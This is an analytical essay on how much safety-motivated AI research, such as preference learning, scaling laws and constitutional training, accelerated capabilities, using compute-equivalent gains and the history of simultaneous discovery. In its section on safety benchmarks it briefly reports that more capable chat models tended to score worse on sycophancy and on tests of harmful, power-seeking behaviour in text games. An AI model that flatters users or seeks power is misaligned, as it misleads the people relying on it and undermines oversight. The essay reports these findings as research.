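# Estimating How Much Safety-Motivated Techniques Accelerated AI Capabilities

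## What is being estimated, and why it is disputed

Researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI developed several of the methods that companies now use to build it. Their field, AI safety, tries to reduce the risks from AI systems, including the risk that very capable systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Some of its methods also made AI products more useful. Since the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, people in the field have argued over how much sooner today's AI arrived as a result. The disputed quantity is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a capability arrived than it would have if nobody had done or published the work in question. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want.

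Published estimates range from days to years. Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training AI from human preferences, guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 on that technique and on early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading AI companies, guessed in 2025 that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and blamed safety researchers there for much of that speedup.

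The two figures differ by a factor of hundreds, but they are estimates of different things. Christiano's covers one person's work, while Ellen's covers a whole company, including its fundraising and the many employees who had no special interest in safety. Ellen's is about how much earlier a 2022 consumer product arrived, and Christiano's is about a far more powerful system that did not exist when he made the guess. A person could accept both numbers, because a product can arrive years early and the later system only slightly early if something else, such as the supply of chips, sets the later date. Christiano and Ellen do disagree about the history, mainly about whether other companies would soon have done the same things, but the gap between their figures is a poor measure of how much they disagree.

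### Where the techniques fit

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs the network on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help with prediction. The resulting model imitates text well but is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

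Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model, which imitates text, into something people can use by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, that material consists of examples of good answers. Everything after pretraining is also called post-training, and gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes the international scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

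Much of the argument about acceleration concerns two ways of fine-tuning a model and one way of planning its pretraining.

In preference learning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which output a person would pick. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, using video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI applied it to language models in the following years.

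Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. An OpenAI team that included several future founders of Anthropic published a famous set of them in January 2020. Scaling laws help companies plan, but don't improve any model by themselves. A company can train small models, extrapolate from their results and judge whether a far more expensive model is worth the money.

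Constitutional training uses a written set of principles. A model criticises and revises its own draft answers using these principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits them better. These judgements, called AI feedback, replace some of the human comparisons. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

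Safety work may make AI more capable because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues, people cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, may therefore limit progress, in which case improving it would speed progress up. Other safety methods make a model worse at its tasks. Researchers call this loss of performance the safety tax, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low safety tax. The techniques in dispute are ones that companies adopted, and companies had commercial reasons to choose those that improved their products. RLHF, one of these techniques, is therefore probably a bad guide to how much the average piece of safety research accelerates capabilities.

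### Mixed motives

A safety-motivated technique is a method whose developers gave reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for the work, regardless of how it was later used. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly covers techniques that researchers proposed to prevent catastrophic risks from highly capable general-purpose systems. The definition depends on motive rather than effect because, if a technique stopped counting as safety work once it made models more capable, then by definition no safety work could have accelerated capabilities.

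It is hard to say which techniques were motivated by safety, because people rarely have only one reason for their work. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and OpenAI, collected examples in *What just happened?* (2026), a long essay on how safety researchers helped to advance AI. In one, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, led OpenAI's effort to build larger language models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that the aim was a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Another example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined. A colleague who replied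 to the essay remembers telling the people involved that Schulman's argument was poor.

In its first paper, Anthropic set out to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as "a laboratory for alignment". Ngo does not claim to know which of the paper's authors sincerely put safety first and which were rationalising a wish to build the most capable AI they could. The paper has many authors, so it may not have had a single motive. Scaling laws are also a borderline case, because the team's leader had safety arguments for studying larger models, but any company planning to build one would have wanted the result.

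Tests do not separate the two kinds of work cleanly either. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), reported in reply to Ngo that scores on about half of the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capabilities, including scores on tests of alignment with human preferences.

Relying on stated reasons at least gives outsiders something to check. Whether those reasons are sincere may matter for judging the people, but it does not change the size of the effect, because a chatbot is equally useful whether its makers were worried about catastrophe or market share.

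### Removing a technique, a paper, a person or a company

Any claim about acceleration compares the actual world with one in which something is missing, and writers on the subject remove different things.

An estimate of acceleration depends on whether we imagine that a technique never existed or only that it was never published. If it had never existed, OpenAI would have had to release whatever the next best method gave. If it had only gone unpublished, its inventors would have kept using it while everyone else had to rediscover it, hire somebody who knew it or do without. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is an example of a technique that existed before most of the field had it. According to an essay by Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew of it more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it widely, for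 fear of accelerating capabilities. Someone else who had argued for keeping quiet about it wrote in reply to the essay that the effect of doing so was unclear, and that they might not do the same again.

Withheld work also skews the evidence. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, replied to Ngo that the group had discussed several promising ways to get more out of language models in early 2023 but had written up none of them. A history based on published papers omits such ideas, so it can include cases where safety researchers sped up capabilities but will mostly miss cases where they held back.

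Researchers who move between labs can influence what their new lab builds, as well as bringing techniques with them. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and, according to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, tipped DeepMind towards building large language models. Irving could not tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's unreleased models, but he made a strong case for language models and had the authority of someone who had seen the work from inside. An estimate of Irving's effect on capabilities has to include this influence, minus any shift towards language models that DeepMind would have made without him, while an estimate of RLHF's effect leaves it out.

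The largest counterfactual change is to remove a whole company. Without OpenAI, there would be no OpenAI research, no Microsoft investment in the company, no ChatGPT launch and no alarm at Google in response. Much of this has little to do with safety research, even if worries about safety helped motivate the company's founding. Ellen's estimate is of this kind, so inferring the effect of any one technique from it requires a further argument.

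These effects also do not simply add together. If a product needed both a training method and an investor's money, removing either one would delay it by the full amount, so adding the two delays would count the same months twice.

### Size of the gain, replacement delay, persistence

Suppose a baker finds a way to make dough rise in two hours, when the best method anyone else in town has takes three. The size of the gain is one hour, and comparing the new method with not raising the dough at all would overstate it. A rival working on similar ideas would have found the same method, or one about as good, by spring. The time until then is the replacement delay, and the first baker deserves credit for the town's faster bread only during that period.

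Persistence is the share of an early lead that still brings later milestones forward once everyone has the technique or a substitute. Suppose the baker wants to open a second shop. If a lack of money is delaying it, the extra sales bring the opening forward. But if the shop has to wait two more years for a mill to be finished, it opens on the same day with or without the faster dough, so persistence is zero.

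The gain from preference learning is how much better it makes a model than the best alternative available at the time, which was probably supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. Comparing a finished chatbot with a raw pretrained model overstates the gain from RLHF, because it includes improvements that any kind of fine-tuning would have produced. The replacement delay depends on who else was working on the problem and how badly they needed a solution. Christiano expects that others would have done the work once it mattered commercially, while Ellen doubts that any other company was ready to do what OpenAI did.

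Persistence depends on what limits the later steps. An early chatbot has little effect on when more powerful systems arrive if the limit is chips and power, but it matters more if the limit is money and attention, because ChatGPT attracted a great deal of both. Persistence would be lower if there is an overhang, unused potential that builds up while something holds progress back and that developers can later release quickly. A world that started late would then make up part of the lost time.

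If any one of the three is low, the effect on distant milestones is small. For example, even an enormous gain brings those milestones forward by only a month if a competitor would have matched it in a month.

Whether an earlier arrival is good or bad is a separate question. Even Ngo, whose essay harshly criticises the field's record, is not confident that accelerating capabilities has been bad for the world. Ngo's main complaint is about reasoning. People can tell many stories about what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe any of them, and those who know the details best usually took part in the events and have a stake in the answer. Ngo would treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. One reader replied that rationalisation is probably common but that there is no great alternative to trying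 to work out the counterfactuals. That seems right, at least for anyone who has to act on the answer.

### What depends on the answer

Publication is the most direct case. If others would find a technique within months, keeping it secret delays them only briefly and withholds the result from outside safety researchers. If they would need years, publishing it gives up that lead. Sam Marks, who heads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check), said in reply to Ngo that he publishes less than before. One of his reasons is that some of the work also makes models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about accelerating competitors.

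Funders have to choose between kinds of research. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* takes RLHF as evidence that practical alignment methods contribute significantly to AI progress, and recommends work on robust alignment benchmarks, which could help with future systems while adding less to present ones. Its case is much weaker if the acceleration was a matter of days. The post also applies the idea of persistence to safety. If automated researchers eventually do a year's worth of alignment research in a day, an early start on today's methods will have made little difference. Funders who want to reward restraint also have trouble seeing it. Kulveit reports that the Prague group, which left its ideas unpublished, had trouble keeping people and raising money.

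The dispute also bears on where individual researchers choose to work. Marks wrote that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, and that if those choices made things worse, he ought to change his own course. He accepted many of Ngo's examples of alignment work speeding up investment and capabilities. Before rethinking his career, though, he wanted an equally careful account of the good that the same work had done.

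## Measuring the size of a technique's gain

There is no obvious way to tell whether a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is larger than an improvement in ratings from human judges. Researchers who study the pace of AI progress convert both into compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. More compute makes models better at most tasks, so researchers can work out how many times more compute would have produced the same improvement as a given technique. That multiple is the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

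*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain of a new method B over an old method A. B has gain f(C) over A if training with B on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with A on compute C. For example, if A needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and B needs 20, the gain is 5. The gain is a function of C because B may save more at one compute budget than at another, so the 5 in this example applies only to a budget of 100 units for A. The gain is undefined if A levels off below the score that B reaches, because no amount of compute will let A catch up.

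### Improvements after pretraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the measure to techniques that developers add once pretraining is over, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained on compute C without the technique.
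2. Measure the performance of the same kind of model, also trained on C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the plain model would need to match it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than new experiments. They looked for a small model that beat a larger one with the help of the technique, which usually gives only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) used chain-of-thought prompting to beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it on school mathematics problems. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about nine times the compute, and the gain was about 9. But the larger model had trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated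 the estimate with newer models, the gain was much smaller.

The survey's main result is that most techniques from 2022 and 2023 had a gain above 5 and many had a gain above 20, while the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on arithmetic and factual questions and none on translation. The people who invent a technique also choose which tests to publish, and a huge gain on one test may only mean that extra compute does little to improve scores on that test. The survey is good evidence that post-training work could matter a lot even when it uses little compute, but it is weak evidence about the size of any one gain.

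### Why separate gains do not multiply

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better training methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The system was a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error, or loss. A newer activation function (the formula each unit in the network applies to its input) had a gain of 1.17 over the older one. A newer way of encoding word order had a gain of 1.44, and a change in how the network keeps its internal signals within a steady range had a gain of 1.87. Different schedules for slowing down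 learning made almost no difference.

They then tested the changes together. Multiplying the separate gains from four modern improvements gives a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four at once lost only a factor of 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. These measured figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9 respectively, so the combined gain is smaller than the product either way, but how much smaller is uncertain.

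Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits, so measuring the value of modern engines this way would overstate it.

Ablations can overstate how much a single technique contributed to progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the one that converts into time, the gains measured by ablating each change between the LSTM and the modern Transformer add up to about one and a half times the real total. An ablation also removes a part from a system that engineers tuned to work with it. If that part had never existed, they would have tuned the system around something else and probably lost less.

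The experiments concern pretraining, so applying their results to preference learning is an extrapolation. Davidson and colleagues suspected that post-training techniques combine in the same way, with diminishing returns, but had too little data to check. Gundlach and colleagues point out that instruction fine-tuning and constitutional training make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Measuring those gains requires testing what the finished model can do.

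### Gains that grow with compute

In a second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, the rest fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's gain grows with scale. It is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so it nearly doubles each time that compute rises tenfold. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a lower loss of 4.4. A Transformer without the four later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one, which suggests that the gain from those improvements hardly depends on scale.

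Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of a factor of about 3,360 since the LSTM. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: moving to Transformers and correcting the first scaling-law recipe, a correction worth a factor of 3.7 at that budget. This extrapolates far beyond the models that were trained. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals between 485 and 35,860. The finding that a few changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held under these variations.

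The gain reported in a technique's first paper may be a poor predictor of its gain in a later, much larger model. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, usually helped large models more than small ones. This dependence on scale can also affect how soon others find a technique, since a group with little compute could try a good idea, see almost no benefit and drop it.

### From a gain to months

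Effective compute combines the compute that developers use with the efficiency of their methods. If it grows by a factor r each year, it grows by r^t in t years. A technique with gain g is worth as much as the growth over a period t for which r^t = g, which gives

lead in years = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute).

Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute used for notable models, and the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues works out at 2.83 times a year for improvements in methods. Multiplying these gives about 11.6 times a year. A gain of 5 is therefore worth a lead of ln(5)/ln(11.6) = 1.61/2.45 = 0.66 years, or about 8 months. The lead grows with the logarithm of the gain, so errors in the gain matter less than one might expect. Doubling the gain to 10 adds only about three and a half months.

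Newer growth rates mostly shorten the lead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 5 for compute, and 2 to 6 for methods. *From AGI to ASI* uses a conservative combined factor of 10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction lengthens the lead, because it has methods improving by a factor of only 2.1 a year.

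| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Lead from a gain of 5 | Lead from a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 times | 4.1 for compute, 2.1 for methods (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | *From AGI to ASI* | 8 months | 16 months |
| 11.6 times | 4.1 for compute, 2.83 for methods | 8 months | 15 months |
| 30 times | Upper end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6 months | 11 months |

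Most of these rates leave out post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training contributes a further factor of 3 a year, which raises a yearly factor of 10 to 30. Including post-training makes sense when the technique is a post-training method, but the growth rate then includes the technique's own contribution. An estimate of progress without preference learning, for example, should remove preference learning's contribution from the rate.

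Another way to convert a gain into time is to measure capability directly, without using compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. One could score the same model on this scale with and without a technique, then divide the difference by that rate to get a time. The result depends heavily on the period, though. On Epoch AI's index, which uses the same approach with different units, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. A seven-point improvement equals 14 months of progress at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one.

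All these figures are the time ordinary growth would need to make up for a missing technique if nobody found it or a substitute. If the replacement delay is shorter, the lead equals that delay.

### The next best method

The gain also depends on what the technique is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain stays constant at 2 when compared with ordinary Transformers. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers helps estimate what developers would have lost without mixture-of-experts, since nobody would have gone back to LSTMs.

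The baseline matters just as much for preference learning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, had a gain in following instructions of more than 3,900 from supervised fine-tuning and preference learning together, but more than 130 from preference learning alone. If compute grows 11.6 times a year, gains of 3,900 and 130 correspond to 3.4 and 2 years of growth. Even 2 years is not a plausible delay, because a company without preference learning could have paid for more and better example answers instead of waiting for more compute.

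Another difficulty is that researchers have usually put less work into the method that lost. They long thought that plain stochastic gradient descent, a simple rule for adjusting a network's parameters, was much worse for Transformers than the more elaborate Adam. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 1.67 but cite later work that found a very small one with the right settings. They also note that their LSTMs might have done better if researchers had spent years tuning them at large scale. A fair comparison is with the next best method after comparable work on it. Few published comparisons meet that standard, so they probably overstate the gain more often than they understate it.

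### Checklists and correlations

Some methods for judging safety research consider its effect on capabilities without measuring that effect in units of time. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers fill in a questionnaire, the X-risk sheet, for each paper. X-risks are existential risks, which could permanently damage humanity's future. Eight of the sheet's 15 questions concern long-term safety, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and one is for comments.

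In the part on capabilities, researchers explain how the work helps safety more than it helps capabilities and describe one way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring risks closer. They then tick up to four boxes:

- the work makes progress on tasks that ordinary capabilities research already covers;
- it serves general goals such as reasoning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions;
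- general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people;
- the safety benefit comes with, or through, greater capability.

Preference learning for language models would tick at least the box for general goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training on people's preferences about tasks can make models generally more intelligent, since users prefer smarter models. They recommend measuring a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, which would at least show how large the capabilities gain is.

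The sheet barely covers what would have happened otherwise. The only question Hendrycks and Mazeika describe as counterfactual is whether a future human-level AI could easily take over the safety problem. The issue also comes up in one of their worked examples, a project that used text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To save time, the team had made a popular software library generate text faster. They left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. This argument about replacement is reasonable, but it relies on the researchers' own judgement of how good the alternatives were.

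Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise safety researchers to leave capabilities to the rest of the field, which already works on them heavily. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort. But if the field is working that heavily on capabilities, it would also have made many of the safety researchers' contributions itself fairly soon, so the acceleration from their work is smaller.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used statistics instead of the researchers' judgement. It applied principal component analysis to the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, to find the single weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. The paper then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation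 of 100% would mean identical rankings, and the paper treated anything below 40% as low.

For chat models, the correlation with capability was 78.7% on MT-Bench, a conversation test designed to reflect human preferences, and 81.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. By comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. More capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (−66.8%), and on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games (−49.9%).

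The high correlations are good evidence that a company can raise many safety scores just by training a bigger model, but they don't show that work aimed at a safety score raises capability. For example, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. Yet they note that the score can be a fair way to compare methods for improving calibration on a single model, some of which may leave accuracy unchanged.

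A correlation between safety scores and capability also doesn't show how much earlier a technique appeared than it otherwise would have. Ren and colleagues would have tested the same models and found the same scores whether another laboratory would have published preference learning a month after OpenAI did or ten years after.

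## Estimating how soon others would have found the same technique

Once OpenAI published its paper on preference learning, other researchers could read it, so nobody can observe when a second laboratory would have come up with the technique independently. Estimates of the replacement delay therefore rely on indirect evidence, much of it from the history of science and invention, where scholars have argued for a century about whether discoveries are inevitable.

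### Dates of rival work

The best evidence that others would soon have found a technique is that another group found it independently at about the same time. On 11 November 1974, two teams of physicists, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle. If either team had never existed, the discovery would have been delayed very little. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) uses this case as an example of simultaneous discovery.

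It is often hard to establish whether two people invented something independently. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) gives the example of Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock, who both developed ways of vulcanising rubber. Hancock apparently started only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it. The same problem arises in AI because staff move between companies. A rival's preference-learning project is weak evidence of independent discovery if former OpenAI employees started it.

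Publication also changes what rivals do. Some hurry to finish, which makes the gap between the two papers shorter than the delay would have been if the first had not been published. Others give up and never publish, so an outsider may wrongly conclude that nobody else was close. Structural biologists have partly solved this problem by depositing each protein structure in a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper appears. This let the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein identify cases where two teams had worked on the same protein without knowing it. AI has no such database, and the nearest equivalent is companies' internal records, which outsiders rarely see.

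The date when a rival adopted a published technique shows that the rival wanted the technique and could build it by then, but not that the rival would have thought of it without the publication.

A discovery can also have no effect until long after it is published. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, and almost everyone ignored them until 1900, when several botanists reached similar results. Mendel was 34 years ahead, yet genetics would probably have started at about the same time without him. To estimate acceleration, the replacement delay should therefore be counted from when people began to use the technique.

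### How often researchers duplicate each other

Without good dates for a particular technique, one can start from the general rate of multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups find the same thing independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and remarked that the list "could be extended considerably by further research", as Heleo reports. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had 264 cases in 1961, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025) in *Is Science Inevitable?*

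These lists show that duplication happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. Critics also said Ogburn and Thomas were vague about when two ideas are the same.

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that can be used to estimate a rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was far lower among US patents, at about 0.02% of successful applications, even counting every formal dispute over who invented something first as a real case of duplication.

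Clancy then converted the risk of being beaten to publication into a waiting time. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is p each year, the chance that nobody has published it after t years is (1 − p)^t. The median wait is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Chance per year that somebody else publishes the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
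| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | Almost zero | 1 year |

For a typical paper, it is more likely than not that nobody else would produce the same work within two decades. But the typical paper matters very little, and important ideas attract more researchers. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that science would still arrive at its central knowledge without any one discoverer, but that less central findings do depend on who is there to make them.

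Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, looked only at important inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. Potter found at least one such parallel effort for 105 of the inventions (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). The rate was fairly steady across decades and types of invention.

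The gap between 3% and 55% comes mostly from what the studies count. Potter included failed attempts and untested designs, and chose inventions that had already proved important. Historians have also searched harder for forgotten rivals of Edison than for those of minor patent holders. A list of known successes is still a reasonable comparison for a technique as successful as preference learning, but not for safety research in general.

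Neither figure measures the delay between inventions, though. Potter counts both the transistor and the electron microscope as multiple inventions. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor-like device in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs sought to patent the transistor, but he probably could not have built it with the materials of the time. Two groups invented the electron microscope within about a year of each other.

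These rates can also overstate the delay, since they mostly count people who found the same thing. A company that wants a helpful chatbot doesn't need preference learning if some cruder method works about as well. Christiano has said that the most likely world without RLHF is one in which such alternatives were good enough.

### What citations can show

Citations record who gets credit for an idea, so they can help identify duplicate discoveries. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, looked for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that the field credits both papers with the same discovery. The method produced 10,927 pairs of "idea twins" in biomedical research. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that users can decide what counts as a twin based on how often others cite the two papers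 together, how similar the texts are, how many months separate them and whether a journal printed them back to back.

The roughly 0.04% obtained by dividing 10,927 by the 29.3 million papers in the database is not a usable base rate, because nobody knows how many of those papers meet the conditions for being counted. Clancy points out that a paper needs at least five citations, and that the full text of at least three papers citing both twins has to be available. The method is good for studying what happens to twins after publication, but not for estimating how common they are.

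Li and colleagues tried to test at scale whether breakthroughs come in multiples. They used the disruption index,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) ÷ (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. From a database of 40 million articles, they took 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiple discoveries. The sizes of these groups had a long tail, with more large groups than Merton's model of independent discoveries predicts. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

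The method doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Two papers can displace the same older one without containing the same idea, and the later paper may build on the earlier one. For example, they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's unpublished data, so without her they might have taken longer to find the structure.

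The index can also miss real duplicates. Kim and colleagues show that simultaneous papers score much lower when they cite each other, because everyone who later cites both appears to be citing a paper together with its reference. The two 1974 particle papers would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without the mutual citations, but they scored −0.11 and −0.64. Li and colleagues' method would therefore leave both out.

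Kim and colleagues instead looked for physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in the most similar ways. They checked the 80 most cited candidates by hand and found 34 that acknowledged an independent twin. In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. The 34 are convincing, but the method selects for likely twins, so 34 in 80 isn't a base rate either.

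The citation history of a single technique is even weaker evidence. The first paper on a method may have thousands of citations only because it was first, since the same people would have cited a rival's paper if that had come out instead. Researchers also stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted, so citations can fall because a technique has become standard.

### Tracing techniques inside products

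Technical reports on finished models give a better idea of what companies use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reviews the reports for Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and lists 36 pretraining innovations that the developers used. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total computation in that paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

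Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The team that invented the Transformer ran its experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, although testing some of those nine took a lot of hardware. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would also have allowed about half.

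This matters for replacement because every group that could have done the work might also have found the technique. If one group has a 10% chance of finding a technique each year, the median wait is 6.6 years. With ten such groups working independently, it is about eight months. Many universities and start-ups can get eight chips, so for about half of the innovations, a large number of other groups would have had enough hardware to make the same discovery.

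Compute limits how many groups could have made a discovery, but far fewer may have been trying. In Barnett's table, companies produced 29 of the innovations and academic researchers only seven, even though many required little compute. Companies may have had better engineers, more reason to care about the problem or earlier knowledge of what goes wrong in large training runs. Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming that a method still helps in a large model. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have found ways to test the same ideas with smaller experiments.

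The number of groups able to develop a typical innovation may also be shrinking. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is far less than the largest companies use to train a model, but it would exclude most university groups.

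Preference learning isn't in the dataset, which covers only pretraining. Barnett suggests that experiments on post-training may need much less compute, which would mean more groups could have found the technique. But a group also needs a good pretrained model to experiment on, and in 2020 very few had anything comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Considering only the compute needed for fine-tuning would therefore overestimate the number of groups that could have found it.

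Tracing can also miss a technique's precursors. The dataset includes DeepMind's scaling laws from 2022 and Meta's from 2024 but omits OpenAI's from 2020, which had precursors of their own. The time between an invention and its use in a product is also not a replacement delay. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses a way of dividing work within a chip that dates from 2014. The idea was public throughout that decade, so nobody needed to rediscover it.

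### Groups that had to do without

War and secrecy have sometimes kept a discovery from people who could have used it. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study that compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics drifted further apart with each year of the war. If discoveries had been inevitable, we might have expected the two sides to keep working on the same topics.

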